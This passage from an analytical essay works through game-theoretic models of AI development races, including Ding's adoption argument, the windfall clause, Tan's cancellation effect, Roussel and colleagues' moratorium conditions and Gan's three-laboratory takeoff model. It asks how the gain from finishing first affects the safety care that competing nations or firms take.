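With two nations, *s* is 0.25 divided by φ. Halving the priority share from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers the chance of disaster from 69 percent to 37.5 percent, and at 0.25 the chance is zero. Two nations will therefore take full care even when being first is worth a quarter of everything a nation stands to gain.

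However, the number of competitors matters a great deal. With five, a priority share of 0.2 still leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster, and they take full care only if the share is 0.1 or less.

Nobody has measured φ, and Ding's evidence bears on only part of it. In his Senate testimony, he said that his argument concerned economic competition, and that it may be right to focus on who innovates first when the issue is prestige, control of supply chains or military power. A nation's φ is a weighted average across everything it wants from AI. Suppose economic gains make up 60 percent of the total value, with a priority share of 0.1, and military gains make up the other 40 percent, with a priority share of 0.8. The overall share is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38, and two nations choose *s* = 0.66, so the military portion is enough to cause about a one-in-three chance of disaster even if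 Ding is right about the economy.

### Nations that want to be ahead of each other

Wide adoption can weaken the race even if a government cares less about what its country gains than about whether it gains more than a rival. If both nations can adopt AI equally well no matter who built it, adoption doesn't change which of them is ahead.

If each nation values its own gain minus its rival's, the adoption gain of 1 − φ cancels because both nations receive it. Only the winner receives the priority gain of φ, so the winner is ahead by φ and the loser is behind by φ. The stake in finishing first is now 2φ instead of φ, because winning also denies the rival the priority gain, but it still shrinks as φ shrinks.

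The effect on safety then depends on how the nation regards a disaster. If it literally cared about nothing except relative position, it would see the ruin of both sides as a draw, worth 0. Enmity would be 2φ/φ = 2 at every priority share, and wider adoption wouldn't make it any more careful. So the result needs one more condition, which is that the nation fears its own ruin regardless of what happens to the rival. Suppose it counts ruin as a loss equal to the entire gain from AI, so that a disaster is worth −1. Enmity is then

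*e* = 2φ / (1 + φ)

At φ = 0.8 this gives *s* = 0.28, and at φ = 0.4 it gives *s* = 0.44. Both nations take full care once φ falls to about 0.14. To take full care, they need a lower priority share than nations that care about their own gains, but reducing the share still makes them safer.

The calculation assumes that both nations adopt AI equally well. A nation that expects to adopt it less well than its rival expects to gain less even if it wins, so it has less to lose from a disaster. If it expects to end up 0.3 behind on adoption and φ is 0.4, its enmity rises from 0.57 to 0.8/1.1 = 0.73. Ding has a related worry that a weak China might be a greater threat to the United States than a stable one. He cites the political scientist Michael Beckley, who argues that countries become more aggressive when a long economic boom slows down.

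### When a lead carries over into adoption

The argument so far assumes that a country's gain from adoption is the same whoever finishes first. Ding himself told the Senate that the country that pioneers a method has an advantage in spreading it, and that much practical knowledge is hard to acquire from abroad. Wei and Solingen mention a possible objection to Ding's theory, that countries with an early monopoly may also spread a technology most widely, but they think the Japanese case counts against this objection. They also ask whether reliance on another country's platforms and standards could hold a nation back, and whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it can replace workers and so drive its own spread. If AI can drive its own spread, the nation with the best AI might also adopt it fastest.

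Let δ (delta) be the fraction of its adoption gain that a nation loses if a rival finishes first. This part of the gain depends on winning too, so it belongs in the priority share, which rises from φ to

φ + δ(1 − φ)

Two nations with µ = 0.5 and φ = 0.2 would take full care if δ were zero, but they stop doing so once δ passes 0.0625. A loss of little more than 6 percent of the adoption gain is therefore enough to make them cut safety.

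A nation loses less from finishing second when the delay is short. Suppose it counts thirty years of benefits, spread evenly, and finishing second means it starts receiving them a year late. Then δ, the fraction of benefits lost to the delay, is 1/30, the priority share is 0.23, and both nations still take full care. With a five-year delay, δ is 1/6, the priority share is 0.33, and the level of care, *s*, falls to 0.75.

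Denial of access does more damage. If the winner could keep its rival from half the benefits of adoption, the priority share would be 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 and *s* would fall to 0.42. American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China are a mild version of such a policy. Ding calls the thinking behind them "Fortress America" and says it rests on the mistaken idea that one country can keep the innovations in AI to itself. The model suggests another objection, which is that a nation that expects to be shut out has more reason to hurry. (If the controls also widen the gap in ability between the two countries, that part of their effect makes the race safer.)

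Drezner raises a political problem with a similar effect. In Ding's account, decades pass between the arrival of a general-purpose technology and the surge in productivity, and Drezner thinks even far-sighted leaders have no incentive to plan that far ahead. Suppose φ is 0.25, the adoption gains arrive twenty years after the priority gains, and a leader discounts the future by 5 percent a year. The leader then multiplies the adoption gains by 1/1.05²⁰, or 0.38, which reduces them from 0.75 to 0.28. For this leader, the priority share is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.28) = 0.47, and *s* falls from 1 to 0.53.

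Ding's reply partly supports this concern. He notes that the benefits of adoption go to a large and scattered group, while a policy of leading in one industry has a few obvious winners. Elsewhere he has pointed to the American CHIPS and Science Act, under which the government paid out money for chip factories much faster than for technical training. In reply to the complaint that his theory leaves out politics, he suggests that decentralized systems may be better at training people for a new technology, but he presents this as a question for further research.

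A contest to adopt AI quickly could also be dangerous, for example if hospitals or armies installed systems before anyone had tested them properly. The precipice model leaves out these dangers.

### Sharing the prize by contract

If adoption doesn't spread the gains widely enough, competitors could agree to share them, as firms do under the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues analyze.

Two numbers describe the clause. The pledge τ (tau) is the fraction of the prize that the winner gives away. The other is *donation enmity*, written *d* here, which measures how far a donated dollar falls short of one the firm keeps. If *d* is 0.4, a donated dollar is worth 60 cents to the firm. The pledged money goes to the same causes whoever wins, so only the rest separates winner from loser, and the gap between them shrinks from φ to (1 − τ)φ. Winning is now worth 1 − τ*d*. The priority share therefore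 becomes

φ(1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*)

In the earlier example, with φ = 0.8, *d* = 0.4 and µ = 1, a pledge of half the prize was enough for full care. With µ = 0.5 the race is more dangerous. Without a clause, the two firms choose *s* = 0.31 and each expects a payoff of 0.19. They have to pledge 79 percent of the prize to bring the priority share just under 0.25, where both take full care. Winning is then worth 0.68 and losing 0.52, so each expects 0.60. Their expected payoff is much higher despite the large pledge because they no longer face a 69 percent chance of getting nothing.

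In Bova and colleagues' main results, firms decide whether to sign the clause before they know anyone's ability, then learn everyone's ability before choosing how careful to be. One example has two firms, µ = 2 and an enmity of 0.5. Without a clause, the formulas give a 23 percent chance of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.58. If the firms pledge the entire prize, they have nothing left to compete for, so they take full care and each gets 1 − *d*. They do better with the clause if *d* is below about 0.42.

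This limit rises as the race becomes more dangerous. With more firms, closer abilities or higher enmity, the payoff without a clause is lower, so firms will accept a worse deal to avoid racing without one. In some cases they would sign even if they would rather see a rival win than give the money away. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers against making a race more dangerous to get signatures, since the talks might fail.

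They also conclude that firms would rarely want to leave once they knew who was ahead, but their own formulas imply otherwise in the example above. Suppose the firms have pledged everything and *d* is 0.4, so the leader gets 0.6 for certain. With no clause, the leader's expected payoff equals its safety level, which in this version is its lead in ability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Any lead above 0.3 would give it more than 0.6. When abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the lead exceeds 0.3 in 0.85² = 72 percent of races, so the leader would usually prefer to be released. This would do limited harm to safety, because the lead is at least 0.5 in 56 percent of races, and the leader would then take full care anyway. A smaller pledge would also be easier to keep. But the clause would need to be binding, because it could not rely on the leader's self-interest.

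The clause also requires a prize that firms can divide. Profits can be divided, and Bova and colleagues suggest that market share or economic power might be too. Military superiority is much harder to divide, and in the earlier example it accounted for most of a nation's priority share. Bova and colleagues leave agreements across borders, and between competitors other than firms, to future research. If the United States and China made such an agreement, no court could make the winner pay.

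## The case that competitors race even when winning is worth little

In the precipice model, competitors take more care when winning is worth less to them. But they might race anyway, because a disaster would harm a competitor that stayed out as much as one that took part. If others are going to race, joining them adds little danger and brings some chance of winning. On this view, even a small advantage from winning can keep a race going.

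### Racing at an expected loss

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry puts more of its resources into speed, which makes AGI more likely to cause a disaster. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value to a firm of achieving AGI, accounting for the chance of disaster, changes from positive to negative, but the firms still race.

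In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Wioletta Dziuda explained why firms race even when winning is worth little. A catastrophe affects firms whether or not they are in the market, she said, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

The precipice model has a similar cutoff, and its formula shows how the cutoff depends on the prize. This calculation is not from either paper, and the cutoff may have a different form in a model with budgets. Suppose a world without powerful AI is worth 0, a safe win is worth *W*, a rival's safe win is worth (1 − φ)*W* and a disaster is worth −*L*.

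1. Enmity is *e* = φ*W*/(*W* + *L*), as before, so each team chooses *s* = µ/(*en*) = µ(*W* + *L*)/(*n*φ*W*).
2. For the winner, building the system is worth *sW* − (1 − *s*)*L* on average. This is negative when *s* is less than *L*/(*W* + *L*).
3. Putting the first line into the second, the expected value is negative when

*n* > (µ/φ) × (*W*/*L* + 2 + *L*/*W*)

With µ = 0.5, φ = 0.8 and both *W* and *L* equal to 100, the cutoff is 2.5 teams. If there are two teams, each chooses *s* = 0.625, and building the system is worth 62.5 − 37.5 = 25 to the winner. If there are three, each chooses *s* = 0.417, and building it is worth 41.7 − 58.3, or about −17.

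Each of the three teams still has a reason to stay in the race. Its expected payoff if it stays is −39, averaged over winning, losing and disaster. If it left and the others carried on as before, its expected payoff would be 0.417 × 20 − 58.3 = −50.

The cutoff is lowest when *W* equals *L*. Making the prize ten times larger raises the cutoff from 2.5 to 7.6 teams, because winning is then worth a serious risk. Making it ten times smaller also raises the cutoff to 7.6, because the teams become more careful. Lowering the priority share always raises the cutoff, to 5 teams at φ = 0.4 and 20 at φ = 0.1. Competitors can therefore race at an expected loss even when only a tenth of the gain depends on being first, but only if there are more than 20 of them. A crowded industry may one day have that many competitors, but a race between two superpowers does not.

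Leaving may also be better for a team if its rivals can see it leave. If one of the three teams left for good and the other two raised their safety level to 0.625, the team that left would expect −25, which is better than the −39 it gets by staying. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly found that when a firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Bueno de Mesquita added that firms may support regulation because a common rule reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety.

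In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the danger reverses at a critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, so limiting computing power could make it more dangerous. Gan separates the effect of the shared danger from the effect of the contest for the prize, so that their sizes can be compared.

### Why the cost of disaster cancels

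In the models discussed so far, teams that fear the disaster more take more care. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026, first posted in December 2025) claims that the disaster's size has no effect on the decision to deploy.

Two states are close to AGI in Tan's model, and either can deploy it at any moment. The first to do so pays a cost *I*. Its system is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise a disaster costs each state *L*. Tan describes the prize by the share that goes to the follower. Rewritten with the priority share, his payoffs are:

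- Leading: *sW* − (1 − *s*)*L* − *I*
- Following: *s*(1 − φ)*W* − (1 − *s*)*L*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *s*)*L*, is the same in both lines. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *s*φ*W* − *I*, so a state prefers to lead whenever

*W* > *I* / (φ*s*)

This is the preemption threshold, and it doesn't contain *L*. Tan calls the disappearance of the disaster term the "cancellation effect".

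A state that compared leading with a world in which nobody had AGI would use a different threshold. It would deploy only if its payoff from leading were above zero, which requires

*W* > (*I* + (1 − *s*)*L*) / *s*

Tan calls this the survival threshold. He calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where each state would rather lead than follow even though leading has a negative expected value.

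Suppose *I* = 10, *s* = 0.8, *L* = 100 and φ = 1, so that the winner takes everything. The region then runs from 12.5 to 37.5. At a prize of 20, leading is worth 16 − 20 − 10 = −14, and following is worth −20. If the disaster is ten times as bad, the upper limit rises to 262.5 and the lower stays at 12.5. Tan concludes that a worse disaster enlarges the region and doesn't slow the race.

The disaster term drops out at every value of φ, so the cancellation doesn't require a winner-take-all prize. The prize still matters, because the only remaining reason to lead is the gain *s*φ*W*, which has to exceed the cost of deploying. Tan assumes that the follower gets almost nothing, because he expects the first state with AGI to dominate the other militarily, politically and economically. If the follower gets more, the preemption threshold rises and the suicide region shrinks from below.

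| Priority share φ | Preemption threshold | Suicide region, *L* = 100 | Suicide region, *L* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 to 37.5 | 12.5 to 262.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 to 37.5 | 25 to 262.5 |
| 0.33 | 37.5 | none | 37.5 to 262.5 |
| 0.2 | 62.5 | none | 62.5 to 262.5 |
| 0.04 | 312.5 | none | none |

At a prize of 20 and φ = 0.5, a state gets 8 − 20 = −12 from following and still gets −14 from leading, so neither state wants to go first.

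The region disappears once φ falls to *I*/(*I* + (1 − *s*)*L*), which is 1/3 for the smaller disaster and just under 0.05 for the larger. In Tan's terms, the follower has to receive 40 percent of the total prize in the first case and 49 percent in the second. (The condition printed with his second proposition contains the current value of AGI, which should have canceled. Solving his inequality gives (1 − *s*)*L* > *I*(1 − φ)/φ.)

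Tan suggests a windfall clause to share the prize. If Ding is right about adoption, the follower would receive a large share without a treaty, and the leader wouldn't have to give anything up. But adoption alone may not lower the priority share φ enough. With a deployment cost of *I* = 1, the region for the smaller disaster doesn't close until φ falls to 1/21, or about 0.05. The deployment cost may also be smaller than in this example, since a state that has already paid to develop its system might need to spend little more to deploy it. With *I* = 0, any priority share above zero is enough for a state to prefer leading.

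### Warning shots and the belief in one's own safety

Tan doubts some people's prediction that a limited AI disaster would frighten competitors into cooperating, as Chernobyl did for nuclear power. His examples of such a "warning shot" include a trading system that sets off a financial crash and a power-grid system that cuts electricity to hospitals. An event like this might raise both states' estimates of *L*, but *L* isn't in the preemption threshold. The follower would still lose the prize, so each state would still want to lead. Tan thinks a warning shot would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers post money that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate.

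This seems too strong even within his model. Both states could also learn from a warning shot that their systems are less safe than they had thought, which would change the preemption threshold because it depends on *s*. If their estimate of *s* fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the threshold in the winner-take-all example would double from 12.5 to 25. They would hold back longer because the prize had become less likely, even if they feared the disaster no more than before.

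Sharing the prize would be less effective against another motive for racing in Tan's model. If each state believes that its own system would be safer than its rival's, the disaster terms no longer cancel, and the remainder favors leading. With *L* = 100, a state that puts its own safety at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7 reduces its expected loss from disaster by 10 if it goes first. That covers the cost of deploying, so the state would prefer to lead even if the prize were close to zero. A worse disaster makes the motive stronger. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and sees it in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each defended racing by arguing that others would handle the technology worse.

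The saviour premium doesn't depend on the priority share. A nation that would gain just as much from a rival's safe system as from its own (φ = 0) would still want to go first if it distrusted the rival's engineers. Both sides can distrust each other in this way, though they can't both be right. This seems the strongest argument that a race can continue when winning is worth little, and the natural remedy is evidence about whose systems are safe.

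### When self-interest favors a pause

Roussel and colleagues also assume that a disaster ruins both states, but conclude that self-interest can lead each state to a moratorium. In their model, the priority share φ is the winner's advantage, and *C*, the loss from a disaster relative to the benefit of a safe win, equals *L*/*W* in the notation used for Tan's model.

Roussel and colleagues derive the value of *C* at which pausing (*s* = 1) becomes a better choice than racing (*s* = 0.85). When the rival is pausing, a state should pause if

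*C* ≥ φ/(1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × (chance of losing) − 1

where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ measures the advantage from racing, *s* is the racer's 0.85, and the chance of losing is the state's chance when both make the same choice. When the rival is racing, the condition is

*C* ≥ *s*φ/(1 − *s*) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × (chance of losing) − 1

For two equally able states with σ = 0.1, *B* is 1.5 and each has a one-half chance of losing. The conditions become *C* ≥ 2.59φ − 1 and *C* ≥ 9.86φ − 1. The next table applies them to several priority shares.

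| Priority share φ | Both race ("Preemption") | Either outcome is stable ("Trust") | Both pause ("Safe Harmony") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *C* below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | above 8.86 |
| 0.7 | below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | above 5.91 |
| 0.4 | below 0.04 | 0.04 to 2.95 | above 2.95 |
| 0.2 | never | below 0.97 | above 0.97 |
| 0.1 | never | never | any *C* |

In a winner-take-all race, a disaster has to be almost nine times as bad as winning is good before a state will pause while its rival races. At a priority share of 0.2, it only has to be about as bad as winning is good. Unlike in Tan's model, a worse disaster makes pausing more attractive at every priority share.

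Roussel and colleagues' fourth region, "Subversion", appears when one state is well ahead. With a lead of 0.2, φ = 1 and *C* between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because cutting safety is its best chance of catching up. At φ = 0.2 this region also disappears, and both states pause.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly see the cost of losing control as high, though they don't measure *C*. They point to the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and the new government institutes for AI safety. They also cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't establish whether any government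 puts *C* above or below 1.59, and countries can sign a declaration while racing. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

By contrast, Tan says that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction, which is what the cancellation effect predicts. Roussel and colleagues' model would produce the same behavior if both governments thought *C* was low, so the acceleration doesn't show which model is better.

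### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. *Against racing to AGI* finds this structure in the case for racing and disputes it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that a philosophy teacher posted in August 2026, also disputes it. Its targets include Aschenbrenner, who had called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful".

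The essay describes two sides that can each build superintelligence or refrain. If neither builds, nothing changes and both get 0. If one builds, it wins safely or causes a disaster for everyone. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. Let *p* be the chance that the first system causes a disaster. A side that builds alone expects (1 − *p*)*W* − *pL*, so it would rather refrain along with its rival when

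*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*)

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, this happens at *p* = 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent is enough. The race is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a *stag hunt* above it. In a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone, each side wants to refrain if the other will, and to build if the other will. A treaty could last without punishments in a stag hunt, because neither side would gain by breaking it. The essay acknowledges that each side would still need assurance that the other was complying.

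The ratio of nine is a guess about what leaders value. The essay calls it conservative, since a disaster could mean extinction. A leader who expected winning to bring, say, permanent dominance or a cure for aging might use a much lower ratio and face a prisoner's dilemma at the same *p*.

A report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for RAND (2025) also contains both kinds of game. In Tan's summary, mutual restraint becomes stable once the risk outweighs the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the report's players choose before the race begins, whereas in his model the race is already under way and each side assumes the other will accelerate.

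Tan's suicide region is a stag hunt if we add the outcome he leaves out, in which both states wait. In the winner-take-all example with a prize of 20, we can assume that a coin toss decides which state is first if both try to deploy.

| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −20, −14 |
| **A deploys** | −14, −20 | −17, −17 |

Each state does better by matching its rival. Waiting yields 0 rather than −14 if the rival waits, and deploying yields −17 rather than −20 if the rival deploys. Both states much prefer the top left cell, where both wait, and neither gains by leaving it. The cancellation applies only to a state that expects its rival to deploy.

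His comparison with nuclear weapons depends on the same expectation. He argues that fear of disaster deters states from a nuclear first strike but not from deploying AGI. For the nuclear case, he sets the payoff from waiting to about zero because neither side strikes. For AGI, he assumes that if a state waits, its rival will deploy. His nuclear threshold, (*I* + (1 − *s*)*L*)/*s*, is identical to his survival threshold for AGI in a winner-take-all race. A state that expected its rival to hold back would therefore count the full harm of disaster in both cases.

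Tan compares payoffs at a single moment and leaves the timing of deployment to later work, but considering timing suggests a good reply on his behalf. Suppose both states know that the prize will keep growing. Deploying breaks even at a prize of 37.5, so each expects the other to deploy then. Neither wants the follower's payoff of −20, so each would rather deploy just before, at a prize of 37, and accept an expected loss of 0.4. But the rival can work this out too and would deploy at 36. The same reasoning applies at every lower prize down to 12.5, where leading and following are equally bad. Mutual waiting can therefore break down even though both states prefer it, unless they can commit themselves to waiting or safety improves before the prize reaches a level at which one of them would deploy.

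### What holding back changes

The two sides differ on what happens when one competitor holds back. In Tan's model, the rival deploys an equally dangerous system anyway, so restraint does nothing to prevent a disaster. In Roussel and colleagues' model, restraint reduces the danger because "pausing" means developing superintelligence with full precautions, and a state that pauses can still win. With equal states and σ = 0.1, a state that pauses against a racing rival wins 18 percent of the time, so the chance of disaster falls from 15 percent to about 12 percent. When *C* is large, this small reduction is worth more than the lost chance of winning.

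A small change to their model removes the disagreement. Suppose a state that pauses against a racing rival never wins. Pausing then gives it 0.85(1 − φ) − 0.15*C*. Racing gives it 0.85(1 − φ/2) − 0.15*C*, since it wins half the time. *C* cancels and racing is better by 0.425φ, so racing is the best reply to a racing rival whenever φ is above zero, however terrible the disaster. For *C* to cancel, the disaster must be shared, and a competitor's restraint must have no effect on how likely it is.

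In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, but their speeds affect how soon it comes. The danger does restrain them there. Firms that are level with each other pause while their capabilities are only a little beyond what is safe, but race once they are far beyond it. (Constant racing can also be an equilibrium, and faster safety research doesn't necessarily remove it.)

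If restraint by one side changes nothing, wide adoption has less effect on the race than the precipice model suggests. In the August 2026 essay's game, if one side builds, the other's best reply is to build too at any φ above zero. The threshold *W*/(*W* + *L*) doesn't depend on the loser's payoff, so raising that payoff can't turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

It can, however, make a stag hunt easier to win. Suppose *p* is 15 percent and a disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good. A side that refrains gives up some advantage if its rival builds, and it avoids a large loss if its rival refrains too. Let *q* be its confidence that the rival will refrain. Refraining is the better choice when

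*q* × (0.15 × 10 − 0.85) > (1 − *q*) × 0.425φ

In a winner-take-all race (φ = 1), *q* has to be above 40 percent, but at φ = 0.2 it only has to be above 12 percent. A government that expects to gain from AI no matter who builds it could therefore take a chance on a rival it mostly distrusts.

The effect of one competitor's restraint probably depends on who is holding back. If one of thirty similar laboratories stops, the others will build much the same systems at much the same time, so Tan's assumption is nearly true. But when the competitors are two superpowers, one of them stopping removes half of the competition and the other's main reason to hurry. The argument that racing is unavoidable is therefore weakest for the United States and China, the two states Tan had in mind.

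## How much of the haste comes from the prize: a calibrated estimate

Competitors may hurry because they want the prize and because each bears only part of the danger its own speed creates. Wide adoption of AI would shrink the prize for finishing first but wouldn't make anyone bear more of the danger. Its effect on a race therefore depends on how much of the haste comes from the prize. Gan estimates this in a model of three AI companies by removing each motive in turn. He attributes most of the haste to the prize when the danger is high, but the proportion depends heavily on how he sets up the calculation.

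### Three laboratories and a takeoff period

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when an AI system can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when a system surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its computing power (compute), which doubles every six months, among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Gan fixes the share for safety research at 5 percent, so a laboratory chooses only the share for capability research, which then stays the same for the whole period. A laboratory can therefore increase its safety effort only by giving less compute to capability research, which slows its progress.

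Doubling the share of compute that a laboratory spends on research, from a quarter to a half, shortens the takeoff period only from about 22 months to 18. The gain is limited because four times the research compute merely doubles the pace, and because a slower laboratory has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

Part of the danger comes from using a capable system and builds up month by month. The rest comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research reduces both. A year of it, at the 5 percent level, cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. A slower laboratory has more safety knowledge at each stage but also spends longer there, and in the baseline the added knowledge lowers the hazard more than the added time raises it. Laboratories that put half their compute into research face a 75 percent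 chance of catastrophe, with three quarters of the cumulative hazard in roughly the last three months.

If there is no catastrophe, every laboratory keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π (capital pi). Each month of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by exp(κ), where κ (kappa) measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. With κ at 0.075, a lead of one year multiplies the odds by about 2.5, and a laboratory that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time. A catastrophe at any laboratory leaves all of them with nothing. (Since nobody ends up below zero, no one in this model races at an expected loss, as firms do in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.)

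### When a laboratory stops speeding up

Gan's central quantity is the *value of a month*, *V*, the amount by which one more month of delay by all the laboratories lowers cumulative hazard. If *V* is 1 percent a month, a month's delay lowers cumulative hazard by 0.01. In the baseline, *V* rises with the share of compute spent on research, so delay reduces hazard most when the laboratories are going fastest.

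The other symbols are:

- *N*, the number of laboratories, which is 3
- *r*, the discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth for arriving a month later, which is 0.25 percent
- κ, the sensitivity of the prize to arrival dates, which is 0.075 a month
- π, the *prize share*, Π/(Π + *NB*), which is the prize as a fraction of everything the laboratories stand to gain together. It is 0.50 in the baseline, and it has nothing to do with circles.

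Suppose the laboratories are level and one of them considers finishing a month earlier.

1. If all of them finished a month earlier, cumulative hazard would rise by *V*. Each laboratory's system carries 1/*N* of the hazard, so when only one speeds up, the rise is *V*/*N*.
2. The laboratory gains *r* by receiving its payoff a month sooner.
3. Its chance of winning rises by κ × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*). Multiplying this by the prize Π and dividing by the laboratory's expected payoff, Π/*N* + *B*, gives a proportional gain of κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.
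4. It stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain, so *V*/*N* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Multiplying by *N* gives

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

With the baseline numbers, the right side is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25, which rounds to 8.3 percent a month. A laboratory won't accept a month's delay unless it reduces cumulative hazard by at least that much.

Under a common rule, all the laboratories slow down together. None loses ground to a rival, and the full reduction in hazard counts, so the condition is *V* = *r*. The industry would accept a month's delay for a 0.25 percent reduction in hazard, about one thirty-third of the 8.3 percent. Gan attributes 0.25 percentage points of that 8.3 percent to discounting, 0.50 to the hazard that each laboratory adds but doesn't count, and 7.5 to the contest for the prize.

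### What happens when the prize shrinks

The next table shows what the laboratories do when these inputs change. The second column gives the value of a month at which they would stop speeding up.

| Experiment | *V* at which they stop | Compute on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (π = 0.50) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize share cut to 0.25 | 4.5% | 8.4% | 29 months | 48.7% |
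| Prize share raised to 0.75 | 12% (never reached) | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| No reward for speed (κ = 0) | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest kept, each laboratory counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(Gan doesn't print the 37 months, which follow from his formula for arrival dates.)

Cutting the prize share in half lowers the chance of catastrophe by 26 percentage points. Raising the share by half adds only 6 points, because the laboratories then put everything except the fixed 5 percent for safety into research and can't go any faster. The best common rule that delays the finish by no more than a year leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe, and halving the prize share lowers the chance almost as much as that rule does.

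The prize share π isn't the same as the priority share φ, but one can convert between them. A winner gets Π + *B* and a loser gets *B*, so φ = Π/(Π + *B*), which gives

π = φ / (*N* − (*N* − 1)φ)

The baseline is then φ = 0.75, which the cut lowers to 0.5 and the increase raises to 0.9. The fifth row of the table corresponds to a φ of about 0.32, where three racing laboratories also stop at *V* = 2.75 percent. By this conversion, which isn't in Gan's paper, the chance of catastrophe is 81 percent at φ = 0.9, 75 percent at 0.75, 49 percent at 0.5, 33 percent at 0.32 and 12 percent at zero.

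As in the precipice model, a lower priority share makes competitors more careful, and multiplying all the payoffs by the same number has no effect. But a low enough share brings the risk to zero in that model, whereas here laboratories with nothing to gain from finishing first would still run a 12 percent risk, because they are impatient and ignore part of the danger.

Haste also increases with the number of laboratories. With the prize still worth three times *B*, two laboratories put 11 percent of their compute into research and run a 53 percent risk, while with four the research share reaches the 95 percent limit. Gan also tested restraining only one of the three laboratories. If it drops to 0.06 percent research, its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction from a rule that applies to all three.

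### Dividing the gap between two causes

The risk is 75 percent when laboratories race and about 6 percent under a common rule, a gap of 69 points. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If each laboratory first has to count all the hazard it adds, the risk falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39 percent. Gan reports both figures and their average, 65 percent.

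The share of haste attributed to the contest depends on the order in which the causes are counted, because the effects of the contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other. A laboratory that finishes a month sooner gains 0.25 percent from discounting and 2.5 percent from better odds, or 2.75 percent in all. Because it counts only a third of the hazard it adds, it will accept a month's delay only if the delay saves three times that much, or 8.25 percent. Two thirds of the 7.5 percent that Gan attributes to the contest therefore arises only because laboratories ignore most of the hazard they add. His formula would equally allow a split of 0.25 for discounting, 2.5 for the contest and 5.5 for uncounted hazard.

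The 91 percent figure is more relevant for estimating the effect of wide adoption, because it comes from removing the contest first. A low priority share similarly weakens the contest but leaves laboratories ignoring the same fraction of the hazard as before.

That figure also depends on how dangerous full-speed development is. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 75 percent to 25 percent, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if he removes it first and 20 percent if he removes it second, an average of 44 percent. Removing it first closes 58 percent of the gap when the full-speed risk is 20 percent, and 35 percent when the risk is 15 percent. The other inputs matter less. When he varies them one at a time, removing the contest first still closes at least 83 percent of the gap.

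### Assumed speed and fitted prize

None of these percentages comes from observing how laboratories respond to prizes. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half their compute on research, calculates that *V* is 8.25 percent at that speed, and subtracts the 0.75 percent that discounting and uncounted hazard can explain. He then sets κ so that the contest accounts for the remaining 7.5 percent. He acknowledges that this procedure largely determines the contest's part of the 8.3 percent. The procedure determines only the product of κ and π, so the same race could come from a large prize that depends weakly on arrival dates or a small one that depends strongly on them.

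In the low-danger case, where the full-speed risk is 25 percent, *V* at the assumed speed is only about 1.7 percent. The contest has to account for a little under 1 percent, and κ falls to about 0.0096. A one-year lead then multiplies a laboratory's odds by 1.12, down from 2.5. The chance of catastrophe shouldn't affect how much customers reward an early arrival. It does here only because the assumed speed stays the same. If κ stayed at 0.075, the laboratories would go to the 95 percent limit and the risk would be just under 30 percent.

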